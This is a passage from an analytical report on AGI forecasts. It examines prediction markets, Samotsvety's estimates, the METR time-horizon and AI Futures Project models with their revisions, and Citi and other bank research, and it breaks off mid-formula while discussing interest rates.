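*Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of these markets, argues that the possibility of OpenAI announcing AGI as marketing pushes the price above the real chance of AGI. The price could also be too low. Sam Altman calls AGI "underdefined", so OpenAI might build something that most people would call AGI and never formally announce it. Another company could also get there first. The Information found that traders on two Manifold markets considered Google DeepMind the favourite, and a Google AGI in 2028 would pay the Kalshi buyer nothing. So the 44% is an estimate of the chance that OpenAI will announce AGI, and it isn't clear whether it is above or below the chance of AGI itself.

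Prices are also an imprecise measure of traders' beliefs because bets tie up money for years. In April 2026, a contract that would pay $1 if OpenAI announced AGI before 2030 cost 44 cents. Invested safely at 4% a year, 44 cents would grow to about 51 cents by the end of 2029. If the stake earns no interest, buying the contract makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above roughly 51%. Betting against costs 56 cents, which would grow to about 65 cents, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is below roughly 35%. A price of 44 cents is therefore compatible with traders believing anything from 35% to 51%, before trading fees.

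The rules of both Manifold markets changed while people were betting. Both originally defined AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In November 2025 a moderator tied them to another Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If AGI hasn't arrived by the relevant year according to that market, the other two resolve to "no". The linked market's creator calls its definition "a work in progress", and it had only 40 traders and about 7,200 mana of trading. With so little trading, one person can move the price a long way, and others have little reason to correct it. Bond and share markets have plenty of traders, but their prices reflect expectations about AGI only indirectly.

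### Samotsvety's forecast

A forecasting team can avoid some of these problems by meeting to agree on a definition and argue about the evidence. Samotsvety (2023) did this on 21 January 2023, about two months before GPT-4 came out, and eight members gave forecasts.

| | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 31% | 20% to 40% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 63% | 44% to 75% |
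| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 81% | 67% to 93% |
| Year by which the chance is 10% | 2026 | 2025 to 2028 |
| Year by which the chance is 50% | 2041 | 2034 to 2060 |

Samotsvety adapted its definition from the Metaculus question about a long Turing test, so the definition required no robotics. An AI had to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could also consult experts. At least half of the judges had to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human contestants. The team told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition and not worry about edge cases.

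In its previous forecast, in 2022, the team had given a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. The 2023 average reached 50% a year before that 20-year period ended, so the members now thought AGI considerably more likely in the first half of the century. They had spent more time on the arguments and had used the latest systems. They were also relying less on general rules such as Laplace's and more on thinking through how AI might progress year by year, including what could go wrong. They thought the chance of AGI by 2030 would be about a fifth higher without the risk of a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, though they were very unsure about this.

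The averaging method makes little difference to the middle of the forecast but more to the early end. Atkinson fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves using the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. He got a 28% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2043. (The 28% in the earlier comparison with superforecasters seems to come from here.) His curve reached 10% in 2024, two years before the team's own average did.

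The forecast gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, which is nearly over. If AGI doesn't arrive this year, removing that 10% and scaling up the rest leaves about a 23% chance by 2030 and an even chance by about 2044. But this adjustment ignores everything else people have learned about AI since January 2023. The members would surely give different numbers today, so the forecast is better evidence of what experienced forecasters thought before GPT-4 than of what they would think now.

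In the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, one reader objected that the Turing test was the wrong thing to forecast, because an AI could become dangerous before it could pass. The reader preferred to ask when world energy use would first exceed 130% of its level in every previous year. This would be much easier to check, but energy use would reach that threshold late if the economy took years to make use of AI.

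### What a good forecasting record shows

Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within 12 months. Forecasters get constant feedback on such questions. If someone gives each of 200 different events a 25% chance and about 50 of them happen, their 25% estimates are probably well calibrated. They have learned to avoid overconfidence and to judge how much to change a forecast when news comes in.

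They will get no such feedback on AGI. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, that wouldn't prove a forecast of 10%, 60% or Samotsvety's 31% wrong. Short-term questions also tend to reward people who expect little change, since governments usually survive the year and borders rarely move. That habit could be a handicap in forecasting something entirely new. 80,000 Hours raises a similar worry about every group chosen for its record on current events.

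A track record on short-range questions about AI is more relevant, but it still has limits. In Epoch AI's survey, median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly very close to the 2025 results. However, people who expected high-level machine intelligence soon were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

Groups with good records also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047 in spring 2026, assuming AGI arrives this century, while the Metaculus median for its harder question was 2033 and then fell to 2030. Their definitions differ, but since they all have past successes, we can't use their records to decide which of them to believe about AGI.

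Two of Metaculus's old median dates have passed without the question being settled: January 2026, forecast in 2023, and October 2025, forecast later. Missing one median isn't much of a failure, but the 2020 forecast may turn out to be much further off in the other direction. If a system meets the easier list in 2027, that forecast will have been 23 years too late.

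## Quantitative forecasting models and their revisions

The builder of a quantitative model has to show how they reached a date for AGI, while forecasters on Metaculus can enter one without explanation. The builder chooses a trend, decides how far it must run before AI reaches some milestone, and calculates when that will happen. Anyone who disagrees with the result can change a number and see how much the date moves.

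For several years the best-known model was the one Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. Like Kurzweil, she used the brain as a reference point, but she estimated the computation needed to train a human-level system, not to run one. One estimate was based on what a brain computes while a child grows up, and another on what all nervous systems have computed over evolution. These are many orders of magnitude apart, so she spread her probability across several estimates and worked out when somebody could afford each one as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median date for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. A serious weakness of her approach is that nobody can check how much computation human-level AI requires until somebody has built it.

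The AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from what AI systems can already do. Its models have influenced recent discussion of AGI before 2030 more than any others, and the group has revised them often enough to show which inputs change the predicted arrival date.

### The date for an automated coder

The group's first milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original method for dating it was to extend the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached the length of task that such a coder would need to handle. The simplest version is:

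months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

In May 2026, METR's longest measured time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. The horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2024, and at that pace the growth would take 37 months. At the average pace since 2019, which is closer to seven months per doubling, it would take 65 months.

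METR's estimate for the same model at a 50% success rate was at least 16 hours. The table gives the date for both success rates and for requirements of one and three working years.

| Success rate and current horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Date if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 3.1 hours | 1 working year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
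| 80%, 3.1 hours | 3 working years | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |
| 50%, 16 hours | 1 working year | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 50%, 16 hours | 3 working years | 8.6 | March 2029 | May 2031 |

Tripling the required horizon delays the forecast date by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about 11 months if it doubles every seven. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by about two years or more. Debate should therefore focus mostly on how fast the horizon is growing.

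The 50% dates are earlier because they use an easier test but keep the same required task length. An AI coder that fails at half of its year-long projects would be a poor replacement for a team of engineers. If the 50% test required tasks about five times as long as the 80% test does, the two methods would give the same date.

None of these dates is a forecast of AGI, because an AI could write all of a company's software and still be bad at deciding what research the company should do, or at doing a lawyer's job.

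### Adding the speed-up from AI research

AI already helps to build better AI, so later doublings may take less time than earlier ones. If each doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, and the first takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

months = *D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

This is how the 80% dates for one working year change:

| Each doubling takes | Date if the first takes 4 months | Date if the first takes 7 months |
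|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 5% less time | November 2028 | October 2030 |
| 10% less time | June 2028 | January 2030 |

The full model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to derive the speed-up from a description of how AI research works. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. The model has three stages:

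1. **Automating coding.** AI takes over more and more of the programming at an AI company. Researchers can run experiments faster and find better algorithms sooner, which raises effective compute and makes the next AI better at coding. The stage ends with the automated coder.
2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is the ability to pick experiments that will turn out to be worth running. AI gradually overtakes human researchers at this too, until a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. The group calls this a *superhuman AI researcher*.
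3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does the research that improves AI. It becomes at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then much better.

The group uses "AGI" for the expert-level system in the third stage, formally called Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Its bar for AGI is therefore well above the ability of a typical office worker.

Computing power limits how fast a company can progress, because even an excellent programmer has to wait for experiments to finish. Doubling the productivity of its staff therefore makes progress much less than twice as fast.

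The later stages rely heavily on judgement. According to AI Futures Project records, Eli Lifland thought in January 2026 that his version of the model placed the automated coder about 18 months too early and AGI about 18 months too late. His own medians were early 2032 and January 2035, which implies that the model's were around mid-2030 and mid-2036. He halved the wait between the two milestones, from six years in the model to three in his own forecast, because the model left out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy. Allowing for these effects is sensible, but he made the adjustment outside the model.

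### From *AI 2027* to longer timelines

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company, with one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race ahead. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary on Astral Codex Ten, describes coding agents triggering an intelligence explosion that passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

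The timing in AI 2027 matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, according to Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His median had moved to 2028 by the time they finished. Lifland describes the story's level of detail as a trade-off, since a vaguer scenario is more likely to come true but gives readers less to examine.

Two forecasting models accompanied the story, and both estimated when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. This is a slightly higher bar than the one for an automated coder. One model extrapolated the time horizon trend, and the other estimated how long AI would take to master a benchmark and then close the gaps between that benchmark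 and real work. Their medians were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected that the models had flaws he hadn't found.

The two men's medians for AGI go back much further than the models do.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
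| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are rough, because Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's medians of 2070 and 2050 from the chances Kokotajlo had given for 2040, and the November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", not AGI. But the largest changes clearly came before either man had a model of this kind, and they have mostly used their models to refine views they already held. Kokotajlo's median dropped by about 20 years during 2020, and Lifland's by 12 between July 2022 and January 2024. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his changed, though he thinks GPT-4 and Cotra's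 revision may have contributed.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April models had, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In the formula, this keeps *r* closer to 1 for longer. Disappointing news about AI was not the main reason for the change, but news did affect group members' personal forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, partly because of Lifland's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs. He suspected that slower gains from training ever-larger models had made him more receptive to that work.

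The newspaper reports of a delay that followed left some readers believing that the group had pushed AGI back from 2027 to 2034. Besides confusing the most likely year with the median, that comparison has several other faults:

- The 2034 date was for superintelligence, which comes after AGI.
- It came from the default settings on the model's website. These were Lifland's estimates, but the stories attributed the result to Kokotajlo, who expected AGI about four years sooner.
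- The website ran the model once with every input set to its median. This is different from running it thousands of times with varied inputs and taking the median result. With Lifland's inputs, the many-run median for AGI was around mid-2036, later than the single run's date for superintelligence.

On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later by nearly three years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about four. Newspapers correctly reported that both had become less confident that AGI would arrive soon, but the dates they gave exaggerated the change.

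### What changed in April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of the delay. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved earlier by about 18 months.

Two of the inputs had changed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. A new version of METR's tests had shown a faster trend, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued it. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

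The simple formula shows roughly how much each change mattered for Kokotajlo. In April 2026 the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years takes 66 months if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, and 48 months if it doubles every four. With the faster doubling, lowering the requirement to one year shortens the wait to 42 months. About three-quarters of the change therefore comes from the doubling time, which rests mostly on new data, and a quarter from a new opinion about what the job requires. These waits are longer than in his actual forecast because the simple formula leaves out the speed-up from AI. Lifland's date moved about as far even though the group reports no change in his requirement, which also suggests that new data caused most of the shift.

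Most of the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shifted in the same directions, but some of them were presumably reading the AI Futures Project and METR, so their shifts aren't independent confirmation.

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and adds two other ways of estimating the date.

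One is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extends the growth of uplift minus 1:

months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

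| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's figure | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The last two rows use uplift values that the group itself discusses. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, a value Kokotajlo treated as close to a lower bound. The forecast date ranges from 2027 to 2030 depending on how much AI helps programmers today, so it is less precise than it looks.

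The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would imply a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure was the median among about 30 heavy users of its coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean from a survey about a different model. The group lengthened the estimate to allow for that model's unusually large jump in ability, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again after hearing other researchers' opinions.

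The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The group extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on things like profit margins and how much computing power a company sells to customers.

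All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo considered this a reason for more confidence because he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also use the same forecasts of computing power and software progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

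The group's third author, Brendan Halstead, trusted the output less. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%, mainly to allow for unforeseen problems.

The August post also clarified that the group's dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or voluntary slowdown. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, though some authors had assumed they didn't. Readers who expect a pause would therefore need to add time to every date the group has published since August, and they can't be sure what the earlier dates included.

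### Grading *AI 2027* against events

If events follow a detailed scenario at a steady fraction of its pace, dividing the scenario's remaining times by that fraction gives a new forecast. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August its estimate was 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure.

The group expected an automated coder in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fit a story that places this milestone about 20 months after publication, since 20 ÷ 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 ÷ 0.6 is about 33.

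*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, was more favorable. It found that nearly everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described progress as only a month behind. However, August was only about four months after the scenario's publication, so a one-month delay means progress ran at roughly 80% of the scenario's pace, close to the group's own grades.

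The measures behind the overall figure varied widely. In February the group scored AI's speed-up of research at only 17% of what it had predicted, and AI companies' revenue at 80%. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, argued that the overall 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, neither of which directly shows what AI can do in the real world. A reply from the scenario's side pointed out that revenue had since risen above the prediction. This is a fair correction, because customers don't usually pay for benchmark scores, but it doesn't address the shortfall in the research speed-up, which matters most for the rest of the scenario. In the August grading, the research speed-up was still well behind the other measures. The group said this was partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

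The scenario's record outside the laboratory is also mixed. FutureSearch (2026) noted that a leading company's model had become a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, as in the story, and that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company. But in a chapter set in mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, which the group accepts hasn't happened. Its largest overestimate was of public interest in AI, as measured by the survey it had chosen. In August, it also did not think the leading companies had reached the level of security described in the story. These results are weak evidence about the date of AGI, since a scenario could get the politics right and the technology wrong.

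### The revision after METR's report

Most of the August forecasts were revised in less than three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the twofold acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI, and Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November 2026.

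In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the authors now think one will probably arrive during 2027, and they give chances of 35% to 65% that AGI, in their demanding sense, will follow before 2028. They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
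| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of self-improvement by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

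The first three methods don't account for any further acceleration from AI, so their forecasts could be too slow. The second also relies on employees' own impressions, which could make its forecast too fast.

The last row gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either something unusual has happened or the model is wrong. Keeping only the matching runs means assuming the first, and still relying on the model for the rest of the future. The authors considered that they might have built the model wrongly and listed possible faults, but could not settle on an explanation. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

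METR's range for the overall acceleration factor is 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration on a multiplicative scale, its own contribution is between 1.2 (1.3 to the power of 0.8) and 2.4. The low end matches the figure used for May, so AI's contribution may have risen sharply since the spring or hardly changed.

A factor of 1.7 would also put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in February it had been the measure furthest behind the scenario. A real surge is possible, since coding agents improved a great deal in between. But the measure is probably very noisy, since it would have gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months, and the authors revised its starting value during that time.

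Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had come close to one by the end of 2028.

### Disputes about the models

The longest-running dispute is about *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Supporters argue that the horizon gets easier to extend as it grows. Going from one-hour to one-week projects requires planning and recovering from mistakes, but someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. They also point out that people don't seem to have a maximum horizon, so an AI that matched people would need an extremely long one.

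This assumption can decide the result almost by itself. In the earlier example, if the first doubling takes four months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months, so the curve reaches every horizon, however long, by September 2029. Such a curve will give an early date whether today's AI is impressive or not. An AI with a horizon of 3.1 *minutes* instead of 3.1 hours would reach one working year only seven months later, compared with two years later if the doublings were steady.

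The blogger titotal criticised the April 2025 model along these lines. In its reply, the group dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth, about the difference between companies' public and internal models. It also conceded that a graph it had posted online was not typical of the model's runs, and that its forecasts for one benchmark didn't fit well with its forecasts for time horizons. It still thought a rough model was better than none. The group gave a more substantial answer in August, when it put the most weight on coding uplift, which doesn't need to grow superexponentially to reach the level required. But in the full model uplift still accelerates as AI approaches complete automation, so the assumption of superexponential growth still matters, though less than before.

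Another objection is that the current horizon depends on which tasks are in the test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on randomly selected tasks from inside AI companies. With a four-month doubling time in the formula, the first factor would bring the automated coder forward by about 17 months, and the second would delay it by four to six.

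A six-month delay would hardly affect the case for AI before 2030. The delay matters much more if the gap between METR's tasks and real work is growing, because real-world horizons then take longer to double, and the doubling time affects the forecast date more than any other input. According to the Redwood estimate, the gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly, but Naam thinks it widens every month, citing OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026. A few more months of company data should do more to settle the date than another round of modelling.

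The AI Futures Model has no comparable data for the later stages, and assumes that research taste improves exponentially as an AI moves further above the human average. If a top researcher, three standard deviations above the median, picks experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would pick experiments 3.7³, or about 50, times as valuable. No human has come near that level, so nobody knows whether such valuable experiments exist. The 3.7 figure is also uncertain, and Lifland raised his estimate to 4 in August. It may understate what the best researchers contribute, since they also choose the direction for everyone else in the laboratory.

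The group usually responds to these uncertainties by using wide ranges and adjusting the output by hand. Halstead, for example, gave a quarter of his simulated futures a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AGI, in case some step of research can't be sped up. He also gave most of them a maximum of two, five or ten years. This is more honest than reporting the raw output, but it makes the estimated wait between coding and AGI depend mainly on his intuition.

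## Bank research and financial market prices

There is no good evidence that Citi has forecast AGI in 2029, though some people credit the bank with doing so. Bank analysts mostly forecast amounts of money, such as AI companies' revenue or their spending on computers, which don't convert into a date for AGI. Financial markets can also indicate what people with a lot at stake expect. If investors thought AI was about to make the economy grow explosively, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to lend money for decades, and long-term interest rates would rise.

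### Citi and the year 2029

Master, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI*, describe for Citi how AI agents might change banking and other industries, but they give no date for AGI. Drawing on the law firm DLA Piper, they expect the data centre market to grow by 10% a year, from $300 billion in 2024 to $483 billion in 2029.

Their expectations for AI itself were fairly modest. They thought fully autonomous agents would have a limited role in finance in the near term, and software engineers, business analysts and support staff would work with AI and keep their jobs. They were more pessimistic about the prospects of taxi and long-distance truck drivers.

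Two other Citi reports cover machines that could replace people. *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts 1.3 billion AI robots by 2035 and 4 billion by 2050. Citi Institute's *Supercharged* (2026) covers self-driving vehicles, humanoid robots, AI software companies and quantum computing. Citi's summaries of both reports give no date for AGI. The full texts might, but if the date came from Kurzweil or the head of an AI company, it would be that person's forecast, and its appearance in a Citi report would not be further evidence for it.

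In *The Rise of AI Robots*, a Citi Institute podcast episode, Shenwei Zhu of Citi's investment banking division used "AGI" to mean robots that can learn tasks and perform them by themselves. This definition is unusual because it might include a warehouse robot that taught itself new jobs but would exclude a chatbot that could do every office job. Zhu gave no date for AGI and said that AI for the physical world is still at a very early stage because developers have so little data from robots to train it on.

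Other forecasts connected with Citi also mention 2029 but are not about AGI, which may explain some of the confusion. AllMind AI's *Citigroup forecasts Big Tech’s AI spending to cross $2.8 trillion by 2029*, a machine-written news summary, describes a forecast of spending on AI infrastructure. AllMind AI's *A top Citi banker warns AI could mean a 'tragic end'* reports that Jay Collins, a senior figure at the bank, expects AI and robotics to disrupt blue-collar jobs around 2028 or 2029.

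Even a clear statement about AGI in *Agentic AI* would not have been an official Citi forecast. The disclosures at the end say that the views of Master and colleagues are personal, that the document isn't "research" in the regulators' sense, and that it "is not intended to forecast or predict future events".

Different parts of the bank also disagree. In December 2024, Citi presented robots that could thread a needle as a sign that the technology was ready to leave the laboratory. A year later, Citi's *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) listed manual dexterity and battery power among the problems with humanoid robots, and questioned whether many jobs need a human-shaped robot. Three months later, Citi Institute counted the rise of humanoids and other AI-enabled robots among the biggest technological shifts gaining momentum. Citi's *Generative AI in 2026* describes 2026 as one year in a "decade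 of agents", which gives little reason to think its writers expect agents to match people at everything by 2029.

### What revenue and robot forecasts leave out

Citi's research department expects AI revenue to reach $780 billion in 2030, up from $43 billion in 2025 (*AI*, 2025). That is an 18-fold increase, or growth of about 79% a year.

Revenue of $780 billion would neither imply AGI around 2030 nor rule it out. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, and more than half of it goes to labour, so $780 billion is only about 1.4% of what the world's workers earn. But revenue depends on the price of AI as well as on how much work it does.

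| Price of AI, as a share of the human wage for the same work | Work that $780 billion buys, valued at human wages | Share of all paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.78 trillion | 1.4% |
| 10% | $7.8 trillion | 14% |
| 2% | $39 trillion | 71% |

AI companies could earn the same revenue from a useful office tool as from machines that do most of the world's work for almost nothing. Competition could push prices down even if their systems were extremely capable, so the most transformative outcome might not produce the most revenue.

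Citi's revenue forecast already looks too low for the near term. On a smooth path to $780 billion, industry revenue would be about $77 billion in 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. This is a good reason to expect higher AI revenue in 2030, but using it to date AGI also requires an estimate of how much a company would earn when it first had AGI. The AI Futures Project tried to make such an estimate for its automated coder.

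The robot forecast is even further from a forecast of AGI. Citi Institute forecasts more than a billion AI robots in 2035 and describes this as a fourfold increase, which implies that it counts about 300 million today. That number only makes sense if it includes simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners.

The forecast growth rates are also hard to reconcile with AGI in 2029. The number of robots grows by about 13% a year until 2035, then about 8% a year until 2050. If AGI arrived in 2029, one would expect growth to speed up in the 2030s, because AI could design better robots and help run the factories that make them. Citi also estimates that a humanoid robot would pay for itself in weeks. Robots that could do any manual job and pay for themselves that quickly would surely spread faster than 13% a year, unless manufacturers couldn't build enough. Rob Garlick, the former Citi executive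 who led the report, expects robots to outnumber human employees within a few decades, according to eWeek's *Former Citi Exec*.

Barclays describes humanoid robots more ambitiously, as machines that can perform full jobs and not just isolated tasks. But its *Equity Gilt Study 2026* (2026) puts the market for them at up to $200 billion by 2035. If a humanoid cost $20,000, $200 billion would buy ten million a year, in a world with more than three billion workers. The robots could be very capable and still replace only a small part of the workforce by then.

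Goldman Sachs published two opposing views of AI in its newsletter *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (2024). Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated that generative AI would raise US productivity by about 9% over ten years. Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, doubted that companies would earn a decent return on the roughly $1 trillion they were about to spend, arguing that AI was very expensive and wasn't designed to solve complex problems.

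Neither argument depends on when AGI arrives. Briggs was the optimist, but his estimate amounts to less than one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, far less than most people would expect from machines that can do all cognitive work. Covello's claim about complex problems looks weaker now that AI solves mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. His doubts about profits could still prove right, because a company can lose a lot of money on technology that works very well if its competitors sell the same thing more cheaply.

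### What bank analysts know and what they gain

Bank analysts have good information about spending and demand. In July 2026, after three new models came out in one week, Citi's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that prices were rising for both model-generated text and Nvidia chip rentals. Its analysts thought businesses were adopting AI faster than suppliers could add capacity. The higher prices are stronger evidence of demand than a company's press release, because customers are paying them. But rental prices also depend on how many chips are available, so a shortage can raise them even if AI isn't getting much better.

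Banks' forecasts of AI spending haven't been very accurate, even though companies announce their spending every quarter. According to AllMind AI, Citi expected the largest cloud computing companies to spend $490 billion on AI in 2026. After the first quarter of that year, the plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon came to about $725 billion, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The two totals may not cover the same spending, but Citi's figure seems to have been about a third too low. Its analysts would have much less information for forecasting AGI.

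They also have commercial reasons to be enthusiastic. *Agentic AI* discloses that Citi may trade shares in the companies it discusses and provide banking services to them. Citi also invests in AI start-ups, and Master and colleagues quote the executive in charge of those investments, who calls autonomous agents the hottest new area for venture capital. Many of their other experts work for companies that sell AI, including Microsoft and Nvidia. Zhu had recently hosted a robotics conference at which about 30 companies presented to about 50 investors. Banks earn fees when such meetings lead to share sales or takeovers.

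Master and colleagues were aware of this problem. They call agents a good marketing theme for big technology companies and refer to the "cheerleading" of those companies' leaders, though they think real improvements lie behind it. But they support their claim that 2025 would be the year of agentic AI by counting how often the big companies used the term, which measures publicity more than ability. Use of the term rose 17-fold during 2024. Their venture capital figures are better evidence, because investors had to commit money. AI start-ups received 37% of all venture funding in 2024, the highest share on record.

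These incentives favour exciting stories about AI, but they don't clearly favour a date as early as 2029. A bank can promote shares in a robot maker by forecasting a large market in 2035. Analysts may even have reason to avoid forecasting AGI, because they would then have to rethink the rest of the bank's work. Few thirty-year mortgages or pension plans based on ordinary assumptions make sense if machines can soon do every job. Analysts' silence about AGI in 2029 is therefore weak evidence that they consider it unlikely.

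### Why AGI should raise real interest rates

In *Productivity & the AI Revolution*, Citi's analysts expect that a large AI-driven rise in productivity would raise real bond yields (yields after inflation), strengthen the dollar, lift share prices and lower the price of gold. They think investors have already priced in at least part of these effects.

Real yields should rise because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. If Elena expects her income to be five times higher in ten years, an extra $1,000 would help her more today than it would then, so she would rather borrow than lend. If most people expect the same, borrowers outnumber lenders, and interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. An expected catastrophe has a similar effect, because people who expect to die soon also have less reason to save.

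Economists usually write the relationship between growth and interest rates as

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

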